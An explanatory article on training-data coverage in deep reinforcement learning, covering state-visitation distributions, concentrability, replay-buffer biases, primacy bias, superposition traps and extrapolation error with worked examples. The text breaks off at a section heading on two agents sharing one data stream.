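# Training-data coverage in deep reinforcement learning, and combining policies trained on biased experience

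## How a reinforcement-learning agent gets its data, and what coverage means

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to take sequences of actions that earn reward. Deep reinforcement learning adds a neural network, a function with many adjustable parameters, which lets the agent work directly from images and other complex inputs. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) lists Atari video games, Go and poker among its early successes. Fine-tuning large language models has since become another major use.

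A reinforcement-learning agent usually produces its own training data, whereas in most machine learning people assemble the data before learning begins. The situations the agent encounters depend on where it starts and how it acts, and its actions depend on what it has learned so far. Its data can therefore include many examples of some situations and almost none of others it will face later. One proposed remedy is to train several policies on different parts of the experience and combine them; another is to give a single agent wider experience. Comparing the two requires a precise definition of when data covers a situation.

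### States, actions and values

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*). A state describes the agent's situation, such as the position of a self-driving car or the health of a patient. In state s the agent takes an action a and receives a reward r, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). This probability depends only on the current state and action. The record of one step, (s, a, r, s′), is called a transition, and a run of steps from a starting state is called an episode.

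A policy π is the agent's rule for acting: π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. The return is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

Two functions express how good a policy is. The value function Vπ(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows π. The Q-function Qπ(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in s and then follows π. An agent that has the Q-function of the best possible policy can act optimally by picking the action with the highest Q-value in each state. This Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation, in which the value of a pair (s, a) equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the best action in the next state.

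Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, turns this equation into an update rule. After each transition the algorithm moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′))

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Suppose the current estimate is 2, the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and the best estimate in the next state is 5. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and with α = 0.1 the estimate rises from 2 to 2.35. The 5 is itself an estimate, and training one value estimate towards a target that contains another is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn before an episode ends, but it also lets errors in one state's value spread to the states that lead to it.

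### The loop between policy and data

Most agents collect transitions while they learn. Their current estimates determine the policy, the policy determines which transitions they collect, and those transitions change the estimates. A cleaning robot that happens to find its first reward on the left will rate moves to the left more highly, go left more often and fill its record with rooms on that side. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), warns that this loop can leave the parameters stuck in a poor local minimum or even make them diverge. To keep some variety in the data, a DQN agent acts ε-greedily, taking a random action with probability ε and the highest-rated action otherwise.

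Learning algorithms differ in which data they can use. An on-policy method evaluates or improves the policy that is collecting the data, so it needs fresh transitions each time that policy changes. An off-policy method can learn about one policy from transitions collected by a different policy, called the behaviour policy. Q-learning is off-policy because its target uses the action with the highest estimated value in the next state, even if the agent took a different action there.

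In offline reinforcement learning, the learner receives a fixed set of transitions and cannot collect more, so its coverage is "inherited, not constructed", as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it. An online agent can steer towards regions that its data cover poorly, provided it can reach them. Chen and colleagues also consider an easier setting, in which a simulator returns a sample for any state and action on request. The learner can then take equally many samples everywhere, so coverage is no longer a problem.

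Off-policy methods can learn from old data, so they can store transitions and reuse them. A replay buffer holds the last N transitions, and each update uses a small random batch from it. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) credits the idea to Lin in 1992 and gives two reasons for it. Mixing older and newer transitions breaks the correlation between consecutive ones, and a rare experience can be used in more than one update. The buffer also averages the data over many recent policies, which dampens the feedback loop, but it cannot provide experiences that those policies never encountered. Under uniform sampling, which DQN used, a state that makes up 1% of the buffer makes up about 1% of the training batches.

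### The state-visitation distribution

How often each state occurs under a given policy is its state-visitation distribution. Chen and colleagues define a discounted version, in which early visits count for more than late ones:

dπ(s) = (1 − γ) × (P(s₀ = s) + γP(s₁ = s) + γ²P(s₂ = s) + …)

Here P(s₁ = s) is the probability that the agent is in state s after one step, and so on. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. Multiplying dπ(s) by π(a | s) gives the share of each state-action pair.

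This distribution depends on the environment's transition probabilities, the policy, and the start-state distribution ρ, which gives the probability of each starting state. Because of the first term of the sum, a starting state s has a share of at least (1 − γ)ρ(s) under any policy. Any other state has a share only if the policy reaches it. A policy's expected return is the average reward under its visitation distribution, divided by 1 − γ, so the return does not depend on how the policy would behave in states it does not visit.

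### Why a table tolerates skewed data and a network does not

In its original form, Q-learning keeps a table with one entry for every state-action pair. Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that these entries converge to the optimal Q-values. The version of the theorem in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires that rewards be bounded, that every pair occur infinitely often, and that the step sizes α for each pair have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. A step size of 1/n at the n-th visit to a pair meets the last condition. The theorem does not require the pairs to occur equally often, and *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (2021) states explicitly that the visits may follow an arbitrary pattern.

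This is because updating one entry in the table leaves the others unchanged, so a large amount of data from one state cannot overwrite what the agent has learned about another. The correct target for an entry also doesn't depend on how the agent reached that state, since the next state is drawn from the environment's probabilities. Once every entry has had enough updates, the largest error in the table shrinks by roughly the factor γ, because the target discounts any error in the next state's value by that amount. Further rounds of updates drive the error to zero. Each round lasts until the rarest state-action pair has had enough updates, so a skewed distribution delays convergence without changing the result.

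The delay can be long. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, the number of steps needed to bring every entry within δ of its true value grows as 1/(μmin(1 − γ)⁴δ²) for small δ, ignoring logarithmic factors, where μmin is the share of visits that go to the least-visited pair. With 1,000 pairs visited equally often, 1/μmin is 1,000. If the rarest pair instead turns up once in 100,000 steps, reaching the same accuracy takes about a hundred times as long.

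A deep agent does not satisfy the visiting condition, because its states, which may be screen images or sensor readings, are so numerous that most never occur in training. There are also too many to store in a table, so the agent computes Q(s, a; θ) with a neural network whose parameters θ are shared across all states. The network has to generalise, applying what it has learned in some states to others, to produce useful values for states that did not occur in training.

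The tabular argument assumes that each state-action pair's value is updated independently, but a network shares parameters across pairs. Training minimises the average squared difference between estimates and targets over the data, so each state is weighted by how often it appears. Errors in rare states add little to this average, and where the network cannot fit everything, it tends to fit common states better. Updating the value of one pair also changes the values of others, and therefore the targets. As François-Lavet and colleagues explain, large errors can then build up in different parts of the state space and spread, and the shrinking of errors that makes the tabular method converge no longer guarantees convergence. DQN computes its targets from a copy of the network that it updates only at intervals, which slows the spread of errors but adds no information about unvisited states.

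Offline learning breaks the visiting condition even for a table. An entry for which the dataset holds no transition simply keeps its initial value.

### Data quality is not coverage

A dataset can record excellent behaviour and still be a poor basis for learning. Data quality is how much reward the recorded behaviour earned. Coverage is how fully the data include the states and actions that matter when the policy is used. For example, an expert who always drives the same route well produces high-quality data with no information about the neighbouring streets.

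*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures a dataset's quality and coverage separately. Quality is the average return of the recorded episodes, rescaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy from online training scores 1. Coverage is the number of distinct state-action pairs in the dataset, divided by the number in a reference dataset of the same size that records a full online training run. The experiments combined six small environments with five ways of collecting data and repeated each combination five times, producing 150 datasets. Expert data had the highest quality on average but low coverage. Random data and a mixture of 80% random and 20% expert data had low quality and higher coverage. The record of a whole training run, which contains both unskilled early behaviour and skilled late behaviour, balanced quality and coverage.

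Whether coverage or quality matters more depends on the algorithm. In the experiments, which produced 6,750 policies, the DQN family needed high coverage, while behavioural cloning, which only imitates the recorded actions, needed high quality. Later results in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) and, for job scheduling, in *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) also favour coverage over quality.

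Counting distinct state-action pairs is a crude measure of coverage because it ignores how often each pair was visited and how useful it is. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) also notes that a fully random policy tries out the actions very well, but only in the states that random behaviour can reach. For example, a robot that moves at random may try every action near its starting point but never get through the door. The scheduling study therefore adds another measure, the distance between the recorded data and the states that a high-quality policy uses.

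### The density ratio and the concentrability coefficient

A more exact measure compares two distributions. Let μ(s, a) be the share of each state-action pair in the data, and p(s, a) its share in the situations one cares about, for example those that a good policy meets in the test. The density ratio is

w(s, a) = p(s, a) / μ(s, a)

A ratio of 1 means the pair is as common in the data as in use, and a ratio of 10 means it is ten times as common in use as in the data. If a pair occurs in use but never in the data, the ratio is infinite. The largest ratio over all pairs is the concentrability coefficient C, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces to Munos and Szepesvári in 2008. C cannot fall below 1 because both sets of shares add up to one, so data that over-represent some pairs must under-represent others.

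The coefficient depends on the choice of p. Earlier theory took the largest ratio over the visitation distributions of all policies, which in effect requires the data to cover everything any policy could reach. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) uses a much weaker requirement called single-policy concentrability, where p is the visitation distribution of the optimal policy alone. Chen and colleagues show that, under this requirement and for finite sets of states, a suitable offline algorithm needs a number of transitions proportional to C, other things being equal. If the coefficient is infinite, according to the economics survey, no algorithm can guarantee a better result than the behaviour policy.

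A small single-policy coefficient is enough only if the learner discounts estimates based on little data. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a learner chooses between two options with noisy payouts, whose true averages are 1 and 0. The data contain many trials of the good option and one trial of the bad one, so C is close to 1. A learner that picks the option with the higher recorded average still picks the bad one at least 7.5% of the time, however many trials of the good option it has, because the bad option's single payout can be high by chance. The suitable algorithm in their theorem subtracts a penalty from estimates based on little data.

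In practice, nobody can calculate the single-policy coefficient exactly because the optimal policy is unknown. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* lists substitutes, such as estimated density ratios and effective sample sizes. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a related theoretical quantity, coverability, which depends on the environment rather than a given dataset. It is the lowest the coefficient could be for a whole class of policies under the best possible data distribution.

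### An example with three rooms

Suppose an agent has collected 90% of its transitions in one room, 9% in a second and 1% in a third. The test starts equally often in each room. For simplicity, assume that every episode stays in its starting room and that all episodes have the same length, so each room makes up a third of the test.

| Room | Share of the data | Share of the test | Density ratio | Transitions out of 10,000 |
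|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.333 | 0.37 | 9,000 |
| Second | 0.09 | 0.333 | 3.7 | 900 |
| Third | 0.01 | 0.333 | 33.3 | about 100 |

The largest ratio, 33.3, is for the third room. With equal shares, a dataset of 10,000 transitions would include about 3,333 from that room. At the existing shares, the agent would have to collect about 333,000 transitions to get that many. Reweighting the 10,000 transitions to match the test distribution gives an effective sample size of only about 800, which means they are worth about as much as 800 transitions drawn from the test distribution itself.

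Even these figures overstate the coverage, because they treat each room as a single state. If the agent has four actions and acts ε-greedily with ε = 0.1, it takes each non-greedy action with a probability of 2.5%. The 100 transitions from the third room then contain two or three examples of each such action, spread over all the positions in the room. The largest ratio is at least 33.3 when calculated for each position and action separately.

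Another 10,000 transitions of the same kind would double the count for the third room to about 200 but leave the ratio unchanged. Better play in the first room would also leave the ratio unchanged, because it improves the quality of the data but not their coverage. The ratio falls only when the rooms' shares of the data change, for example if a second agent added data from the third room. If the single agent's training episodes started equally often in each room, all three ratios would be 1.

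## Why the experience an agent collects is unrepresentative

The uneven shares in the three-room example were assumed. In practice, they arise from where episodes start and end, how the policy changes as it improves, and what the replay buffer keeps and repeats. These influences reinforce one another, and the resulting feedback loop can keep an agent stuck with a poor policy even when its network fits the collected data perfectly.

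### Episodes start in few places and end early

Training episodes usually start from one state or a small set of states, and many end when the agent fails. The agent can record a state 50 steps from the start only if an episode lasts that long. If an agent survives each step with probability 0.9, 12% of its episodes reach step 20 and 0.5% reach step 50. It would need about 194,000 episodes to record step 50 a thousand times.

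Those late steps can matter a great deal to a good policy. Suppose every step in a corridor leads to a new position and a good policy never fails. With γ = 0.99, the good policy's discounted visitation distribution gives step 50 about 61% of the weight of the starting position. In the failing agent's data, step 50 is only 0.5% as common as the start. The density ratio at step t is 0.1 × 1.1ᵗ, which is 0.1 at the start, about 12 at step 50 and almost 1,400 at step 100.

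These ratios shrink as the agent gets better at surviving. If it has a 0.99 probability of surviving each step, 61% of episodes reach step 50. But the agent can practise the late steps only after it has learned to get through the early ones, unless some training episodes start further along.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *State Distribution-aware Sampling for Deep Q-learning*, measured the skew in replay buffers from three Atari games and CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart. They grouped similar states into clusters and found that the largest 20% of clusters held more than 60% of the transitions. They attributed this to agents returning to the starting state after each failure, but the cluster counts alone cannot distinguish that cause from the others described below.

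### A better policy visits fewer states

An agent that survives longer reaches new states, but as it improves, the range of states in its data can also narrow. Like the cleaning robot, the agent repeats what has earned it reward, and designers usually reduce random exploration as training goes on.

de Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Selection in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control*, followed this process in a simulated pendulum task. The agent has to swing a hanging pendulum upright and balance it there. Its motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so it must first swing to one side to build up momentum. It can do this clockwise or anticlockwise for the same reward. The buffer held 10,000 transitions, the record of the last 50 episodes, and dropped the oldest ones first. Exploration noise fell to a tenth of its initial level by episode 500.

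In the illustrated run, the policy could swing the pendulum up in both directions after 100 episodes, though it favoured one. The preference held for the next 300 episodes, and the buffer filled with transitions from the favoured side. By episode 390, the updates that refined the favoured swing had erased the policy's ability to swing up the other way. The preference then flipped several times in quick succession. After each flip, learning relied on value estimates for states that had been missing from the training batches for some time. By episode 507, the agent could no longer balance the pendulum.

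Other results from the same work, with 50 trials per experiment, suggest that a lack of variety is the cause. Agents that kept every transition, and replayed those with large errors more often, reliably learned a near-optimal policy. Because these agents differed in both memory and sampling, a second experiment changed only the variety. It replaced a fraction of the stored transitions with synthetic ones, in which the state or the action was random and the simulator supplied the correct outcome. Learning became far more stable, especially with small buffers. This helps diagnose the problem but can't fix it in a real task, where no such simulator is available. It also suggests that if two agents settled on opposite directions, their buffers would hold largely different states.

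Narrow data can sometimes be better. In a second task, the agent positions a steel ball on a track by changing the currents in four electromagnets. Training on more varied states made performance worse, and the agent did better with a buffer of recent transitions than with a complete record. Even much larger networks trained on all the data did worse than small networks trained on recent data. De Bruin and colleagues suggest that the magnetic forces vary so sharply with position that the network needs all its accuracy for the states the policy visits. The pendulum's two directions, by contrast, are mirror images, so a single network can cover both with little loss of accuracy. Broad coverage can therefore reduce performance when the network's capacity is limited and the test resembles the agent's recent experience.

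### Replay repeats common transitions and drops old ones

A first-in-first-out buffer deletes a transition because of its age, however rare it is. Uniform sampling then adds a second distortion, which Daley, Hickert and Amato (2021), in *Stratified Experience Replay*, call multiplicity bias. They compare the average update that a state-action pair receives in a table with the average contribution it makes to a network's update:

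Table: change in Q(s, a) = α × (average error at (s, a))

Network: change in θ = α × μ(s, a) × (average error at (s, a)) × ∇Q(s, a; θ)

The error is the gap between target and estimate, and the gradient ∇Q gives the effect of each parameter on the estimate. The difference is the factor μ(s, a), the pair's share of the data, which acts as a separate learning rate for each pair. If one pair makes up 90% of the data and another 1%, the first changes the shared parameters 90 times as much for the same error and gradient. The derivation assumes an unlimited buffer and a fixed policy, so the bias arises even without stale data or a changing policy.

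Whether the factor does harm depends on the network and the test conditions. A network that could fit every pair exactly would reach the same solution under any positive weighting, though at different speeds. De Bruin and colleagues note that if the agent will face the same starting states as in training, it makes sense for accuracy to be highest where the data are densest.

To remove the factor, Daley and colleagues sample in two steps. They first pick one of the distinct state-action pairs in the buffer, each with equal probability, and then one of the transitions recorded for that pair. In two small grid problems, Taxi and FrozenLake, this stratified sampling made a DQN agent learn much faster, averaged over 100 trials. It also improved average performance in a majority of the 11 Atari games tested, but only modestly. Most state-action pairs in Atari occur at most once in the buffer, and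 when every pair is unique, the two-step method is the same as uniform sampling. Still, in the game Atlantis, nearly 20% of the stored samples were redundant after a million steps, and the most common one had occurred over 250 times.

Treating similar states as repeats of one another extends the idea to large problems, and the sampling method of Li and colleagues, published three years earlier, already did so. It sorts the n stored transitions into k clusters and draws transition i with probability

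pᵢ = β/n + (1 − β)/(k × nᵢ)

where nᵢ is the number of transitions in its cluster. Setting β to 1 gives uniform sampling, and setting it to 0 gives every cluster an equal share of the training batches. Suppose the three rooms are the clusters, with 9,000, 900 and 100 transitions. At β = 0.5, the third room's share of the batches rises from 1% to 17%. The method achieves this by drawing each of the same 100 transitions 17 times as often, so the network gives the room more weight but learns from no new facts about it.

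Agents that used this sampling learned faster and earned more reward than standard DQN agents on three classic control problems, even with a buffer one fifth the size. The gains on Atari were again moderate. Average reward rose by 9.2% in BattleZone, 18.5% in Atlantis and 8.5% in Amidar, but the paper does not report how many training runs these averages are based on.

### Early data can weigh too heavily

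Keeping every transition preserves old data but gives the oldest transitions more influence on training. Suppose an agent stores one transition at each step, then trains on a batch of B transitions sampled uniformly from all those stored so far. By step T, it has drawn the transition from step t about B × ln(T/t) times. After a million steps, it has trained on the transition from step 1,000 about ten times as often as the one from step 500,000.

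In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) argued that agents overfit early experience and then fail to learn from later experience. They tested an extreme case with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains a policy network and a Q-network together. The agent had to learn to make a simulated four-legged robot run. It collected 100 transitions, updated its networks on them 100,000 times, and then trained as usual. After almost a million new transitions, it had still not recovered.

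A second experiment tested whether the later data were at fault. An agent that made nine updates per step learned poorly. The researchers then gave its buffer to a freshly initialised agent, which quickly approached the best achievable performance, on average over 10 runs. The failing agent's buffer therefore contained enough to learn from, and the fault lay in the agent's networks. The fresh agent also kept collecting its own data, which an agent that learns only from another agent's data cannot do.

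Their remedy was to reset the last layers of the network, or all of it, at regular intervals while keeping the buffer. Performance drops after each reset and usually recovers within a few thousand steps. They scored each method by the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores:

| Algorithm and tasks | Runs per task | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | 20 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
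| SAC, continuous control | 10 | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, continuous control from images | 10 | 569 | 762 |

Of the three algorithms, only SAC has overlapping 95% confidence intervals. The benefit of resets grew with the replay ratio, the number of network updates per environment step. At 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled SAC's performance. On some tasks, such as making a simulated cheetah run, they brought no major benefit. Emptying the replay buffer as well greatly harmed performance.

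Later work disputes the explanation more than the remedy. *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues, 2024) repeated the priming test on a simpler task, with 1,000 random transitions, up to 100,000 updates and five runs per setting. The value estimates grew to extreme sizes, even for the state-action pairs in the buffer, where ordinary overfitting would have given accurate values. Agents with more priming took longer to start learning but could still learn.

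Hussing and colleagues trace the divergence to overestimated values for actions missing from the data. Bootstrapping carries these errors into the targets, and the optimiser's momentum, which adds past updates to the current one, amplifies them. Keeping the policy close to recorded actions during priming greatly reduced the divergence, and rescaling the output of the Q-network's last hidden layer to a fixed length stopped it. With that rescaling, agents making eight updates per step performed about as well as agents that used resets and made 32. In ordinary training, the divergence began at arbitrary times, not only early on, so they conjecture that it depends on state-action coverage rather than the amount of experience. If they are right, some of the problems that seem to come from too much early data are caused by missing data.

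Resetting the network leaves the replay buffer unchanged, so old transitions still dominate the sampling. For this reason, *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) argues that resets are insufficient and replays transitions less often as they age. *AltNet* (2025) treats primacy bias as a form of plasticity loss, the gradual decline in a network's ability to learn from new data, and describes its precise cause as unknown. In tests with noisy sensors, *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the drop in plasticity after each reset became milder as training went on, which would fit a problem concentrated in the early phase. The reinitialisation method in *FIRE* (2026), designed to keep more of what the network has learned, matched or beat full resets on the tasks compared.

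### How a perfect fit can preserve a worse policy

A better fit to the data does not always lead to a better policy. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a small task in which the network fits the agent's own data as well as any network of its size could, and this fit keeps the agent at the worse of two policies.

The mechanism depends on superposition, in which a network stores more features than its internal representation has dimensions. Each feature has a direction in that representation, so some directions have to overlap. The overlap does harm only when the features occur together, because the readout of each one then picks up part of the other.

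The task has three features, and the agent's representation has two dimensions. The agent first chooses action S or action E. The environment then activates two features, each with a random value of mean 0 and variance 1. After S, the active pair is features 1 and 3 or features 2 and 3, with equal probability. After E, it is features 1 and 3 or features 1 and 2. The agent has to reproduce the two active values from its representation. Its reward is a base amount, 0 for S and 0.5 for E, minus its squared errors.

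Let feature i have the direction vᵢ, a vector of length 1. When features i and j are active with values Zᵢ and Zⱼ, the representation is Zᵢvᵢ + Zⱼvⱼ. Reading feature i back along its own direction gives Zᵢ + cZⱼ, where c is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The expected squared error is c² for each feature, or 2c² for the pair. Write gᵢⱼ for c², which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for directions on the same line. Averaging over the two possible pairs gives the expected error after each action:

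Error after S = g₁₃ + g₂₃

Error after E = g₁₂ + g₁₃

If the agent chooses E with probability p, the average error in its own data is

L = p × g₁₂ + g₁₃ + (1 − p) × g₂₃

An agent that always chooses S has p = 0, so the overlap between features 1 and 2 drops out of L. The best representation then puts features 1 and 2 on the same line and feature 3 at a right angle to it, which reduces the error in the agent's data to zero. If the agent tries E, it meets features 1 and 2 together half the time. Both readouts then equal Z₁ + Z₂, and the expected squared error is 2. The error is zero the other half of the time, so the average is 1 and E returns 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. A representation fitted to E puts features 2 and 3 on the same line, because E never activates those two together.

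| Representation fitted to | Return of S | Return of E |
|---|---|---|
| S only | 0 | −0.5 |
| E only | −1 | 0.5 |

With its current representation, the agent would earn 0 from S and −0.5 from E, so it is right to prefer S. Yet if it switched to E and refitted the same two dimensions, it would earn 0.5. The agent cannot learn this from a few trials of E, because they measure E's return under a representation fitted to S.

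Occasional exploration does not help either. When the agent chooses E, the error from features 1 and 2 lowers its return in full, but the fit weights that error only by p. While p is below about 0.38, the best representation is the same as at p = 0, so E still returns −0.5 and learning pushes the agent back towards S. With the base rewards above, if the representation always adapts fully and the agent knows its returns exactly, any starting value of p below about 0.44 leads to S, and any value between that threshold and 1 leads to E. An agent moving towards S improves throughout, from an average return of −0.1 at p = 0.2 to 0 at p = 0, so its learning curve does not show the problem.

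A third dimension would remove the conflict, since all three directions could then be perpendicular. Shi and colleagues prove that such traps also exist when every feature occurs equally often under both actions and only the combinations of features differ. The traps also exist when the agent learns its readout separately from the representation, although this narrows the range of base rewards that allow them.

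In a test with four features in two dimensions, Shi and colleagues found that fitting error did not indicate which action a policy would learn to prefer. They built pairs of datasets in which each feature occurred equally often and took the same set of values, but one dataset took 40% of its observations from action E and the other took 60%. Representations fitted to either dataset reached almost the same error, but E's return was 0.50 below that of action S with the 40% dataset and 1.50 above it with the 60% dataset. Training then continued from a policy that chose both actions equally often, using four independent datasets at each percentage and four initialisations per dataset. All 16 runs at 40% ended up choosing E as rarely as the set-up allowed, and all 16 at 60% chose it as often as allowed.

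### What replay must preserve

Since the neglected action loses because it carries too little weight in the fit, a natural remedy is to keep that weight up with stored data. Shi and colleagues derive a condition under which this is certain to work. Let Δ be the advantage of the best action over the next best, when each has a representation fitted to it alone. Let ε be the smallest excess error that a single shared representation can guarantee for all actions at once. If fitting and return estimates are exact, the best action keeps its advantage whenever its share β of the fitting data satisfies

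β > ε/Δ

An agent then converges to the best action if it starts with any positive probability of choosing it. Errors in fitting or in the return estimates raise the starting probability it needs.

In the three-feature task, ε is 7/16 and Δ is 0.5, so the condition requires more than 87.5% of the fitting data to come from E. Solving the task exactly shows that only about 44% is needed, the same as the tipping point above. When nobody knows which action is best, the stored data have to cover all actions equally. With two actions, balanced stored data would have to make up about 87% of the fitting data to guarantee that 44% comes from E, whatever the agent currently does.

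The remedy also requires the neglected transitions to be in the buffer, but a first-in-first-out buffer may have dropped them. Because the mixture still covers both actions, the agent may choose the better action without earning the full return that a representation fitted to that action alone would allow.

Two other remedies, a penalty on overlapping directions and a bonus for varied actions, act on different parts of the loop. The penalty works only if it is strong enough to restore E's advantage. The bonus increases visits to E, but if it is weak, the two features stay on the same line and E remains as unattractive as before.

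### Tests on trained agents

The proofs assume exact updates, so Shi and colleagues also trained neural networks on the three-feature task with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an on-policy algorithm. They limited the representation to 2 or 64 dimensions without changing the number of trainable parameters, and trained 100 agents with different random seeds in each condition. With 2 dimensions, 96 of the 100 agents that started with a low probability of choosing E came to favour S. All 100 that started with a high probability favoured E, and their average return was 0.131 higher. With 64 dimensions, all agents favoured E from either start. Two pilots had failed criteria set in advance. One used an unsuitable reference for the networks' accuracy, and in the other, 28 trapped agents out of 30 were too few to meet the statistical threshold.

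The trap was much rarer in larger problems. In 140 PPO runs with 16 to 64 features, E's measured return fell below S's in only four, all with 16 features, 8 dimensions and a low initial probability of E. In one of these four, the difference was within measurement error. More dimensions raised returns throughout, so limited capacity clearly lowered returns even where no reversal occurred.

A longer task, with four stages, tested whether access to neglected states could help. At each stage, the agent can choose S to try to leave for an immediate reward, or E to try to advance towards a larger final one. If it executes the action poorly, it repeats the stage. In ordinary training, all 60 agents with 2 dimensions came to favour leaving, whatever their initial preference. They earned 0.61 on average, compared with 1.67 for agents with 64 dimensions. The two stable outcomes of the small task did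 not appear.

Shi and colleagues then continued training two copies of each separately pretrained 2-dimensional agent. One copy always started from the first stage, while the other started from all four stages equally often for a time before returning to first-stage starts. The temporary change raised the average final return from 0.47 to 1.23 and improved it in all 20 pairs. It also helped in all 20 pairs when the representation was frozen, so part of the benefit came from using the same representation better. The agents' pretraining had included balanced practice on E. In single-seed trials, similar late exposure did not rescue an agent that had already had long ordinary training.

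The remaining tests used public benchmarks. In MiniGrid DoorKey, a PPO agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Starting some training episodes after one of these steps improved both success and return in 11 of 12 paired comparisons. Varying key positions and door states improved success in only 7 of 12. Starting episodes partway through requires the experimenter to be able to place the agent in later states.

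Existing SAC and TD-MPC2 agents received further training on two robot tasks from DMControl, a suite of simulated physical tasks. TD-MPC2 learns a model of the environment and plans with it. One change to the training rebalanced the replay across the phases of the task, and another weakly penalized overlapping representations.

| Agent and task | No change | Rebalanced replay | Weak overlap penalty |
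|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, Finger-turn-hard | 749 | 863 | 826 |
| TD-MPC2, Hopper-hop | 177 | 206 | 184 |
| SAC, Finger-turn-hard | 258 | 269 | 248 |
| SAC, Hopper-hop | 40 | 29 | 51 |

Rebalanced replay improved TD-MPC2 on both tasks across all three original training seeds, but it lowered SAC's return on Hopper-hop. The figures are averages over repeated evaluations of selected agents, so their spread is weak evidence of how much new training runs would vary. A penalty ten times as strong cut TD-MPC2's return on Hopper-hop to 103.

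The last test used Crafter, a survival game in which agents get better tools late and rarely. DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of the game and trains its policy on imagined sequences, normally gives all replayed experience equal weight when fitting the model. Shi and colleagues kept 75% of the weight uniform and split the other 25% equally among four groups of experience, defined by the best tool the agent held. Over a million steps, this raised the average training score from 7.83 to 8.43, with a gain in all three paired runs. They acknowledge that gains on the public tasks do not show that superposition was the cause, because extra weight on rare experience could help whenever a network has learned too little from it.

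## How gaps in the data become wrong values and wrong actions

When a state-action pair is rare in the training data, the agent has little evidence to constrain its estimate of the pair's value. Errors in that estimate do harm mainly by spreading to other states. The Q-learning target uses the highest value estimate in the next state, so one overestimated action can distort the values of states that the agent has recorded thousands of times.

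Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named these wrong estimates extrapolation error and traced them to three sources. The dataset may contain nothing similar to the state-action pair being evaluated. It may contain too few samples of the pair to show how often each outcome follows it. Or it may contain enough samples, but the training loss gives them little weight because other pairs are far more common.

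### An example with two states

Suppose an agent acts in two states, A and B, with γ = 0.9. In A it can stop, which ends the episode with a reward of 5, or continue to B for no reward. In B it can take a familiar action, which ends the episode with a reward of 4, or an unfamiliar one, which ends it with a reward of 0. The best plan is to stop in A, since continuing is worth at most 0.9 × 4 = 3.6.

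The dataset contains thousands of transitions for every action except the unfamiliar one, for which it has none. The network still outputs a value for that action, and this value depends on the network's initial parameters and what it has learned about other state-action pairs. Suppose the value is 10.

| State and action | Transitions in the data | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stop | thousands | 5 | 5 |
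| A, continue | thousands | 3.6 | 9 |
| B, familiar action | thousands | 4 | 4 |
| B, unfamiliar action | none | 0 | 10 |

The target for continuing from A is 0 + 0.9 × max(4, 10) = 9, so the agent continues to B, takes the unfamiliar action and earns 0 instead of 5. Every recorded transition from A is accurate, and more of them would only make the network fit the 9 more closely. If other states led to A, the error would spread to them, shrinking by the factor γ at each step. At γ = 0.99, about 90% of it would remain after ten steps.

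Taking the maximum pushes values upward even when the errors average to zero. Suppose the estimate for the unfamiliar action is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low. The higher of the two estimates in B is then 10 half the time and 4 the other half, so it averages 7 instead of 4.

An agent that collects its own data can correct an overestimate by trying the action. If it keeps its values in a table and uses a step size of 0.1, trying the unfamiliar action nine times lowers the estimate from 10 to 3.9, below the value of the familiar action. An underestimate is harder to correct because the agent tries that action only when it explores. An offline agent can't correct either error because it collects no new data.

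Fujimoto and colleagues prove that tabular Q-learning on fixed data converges to the optimal values of a modified problem, in which every unrecorded state-action pair ends the episode with a reward equal to its initial table entry. The agent in the example would learn the right plan if that entry started at 0 and the wrong one if it started at 10. A neural network has no separate entry for each pair, so its estimate for an unrecorded pair can change throughout training.

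One remedy is to take the maximum only over actions in the data. In the example, the target for continuing then falls to 3.6 and the agent stops in A. For deterministic environments, Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a tabular version of this rule matches or beats the behaviour policy from every recorded state. Their algorithm for larger problems, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), uses a generative model to propose actions similar to the recorded ones and picks the one with the highest estimated value.

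### Two agents, one stream of data

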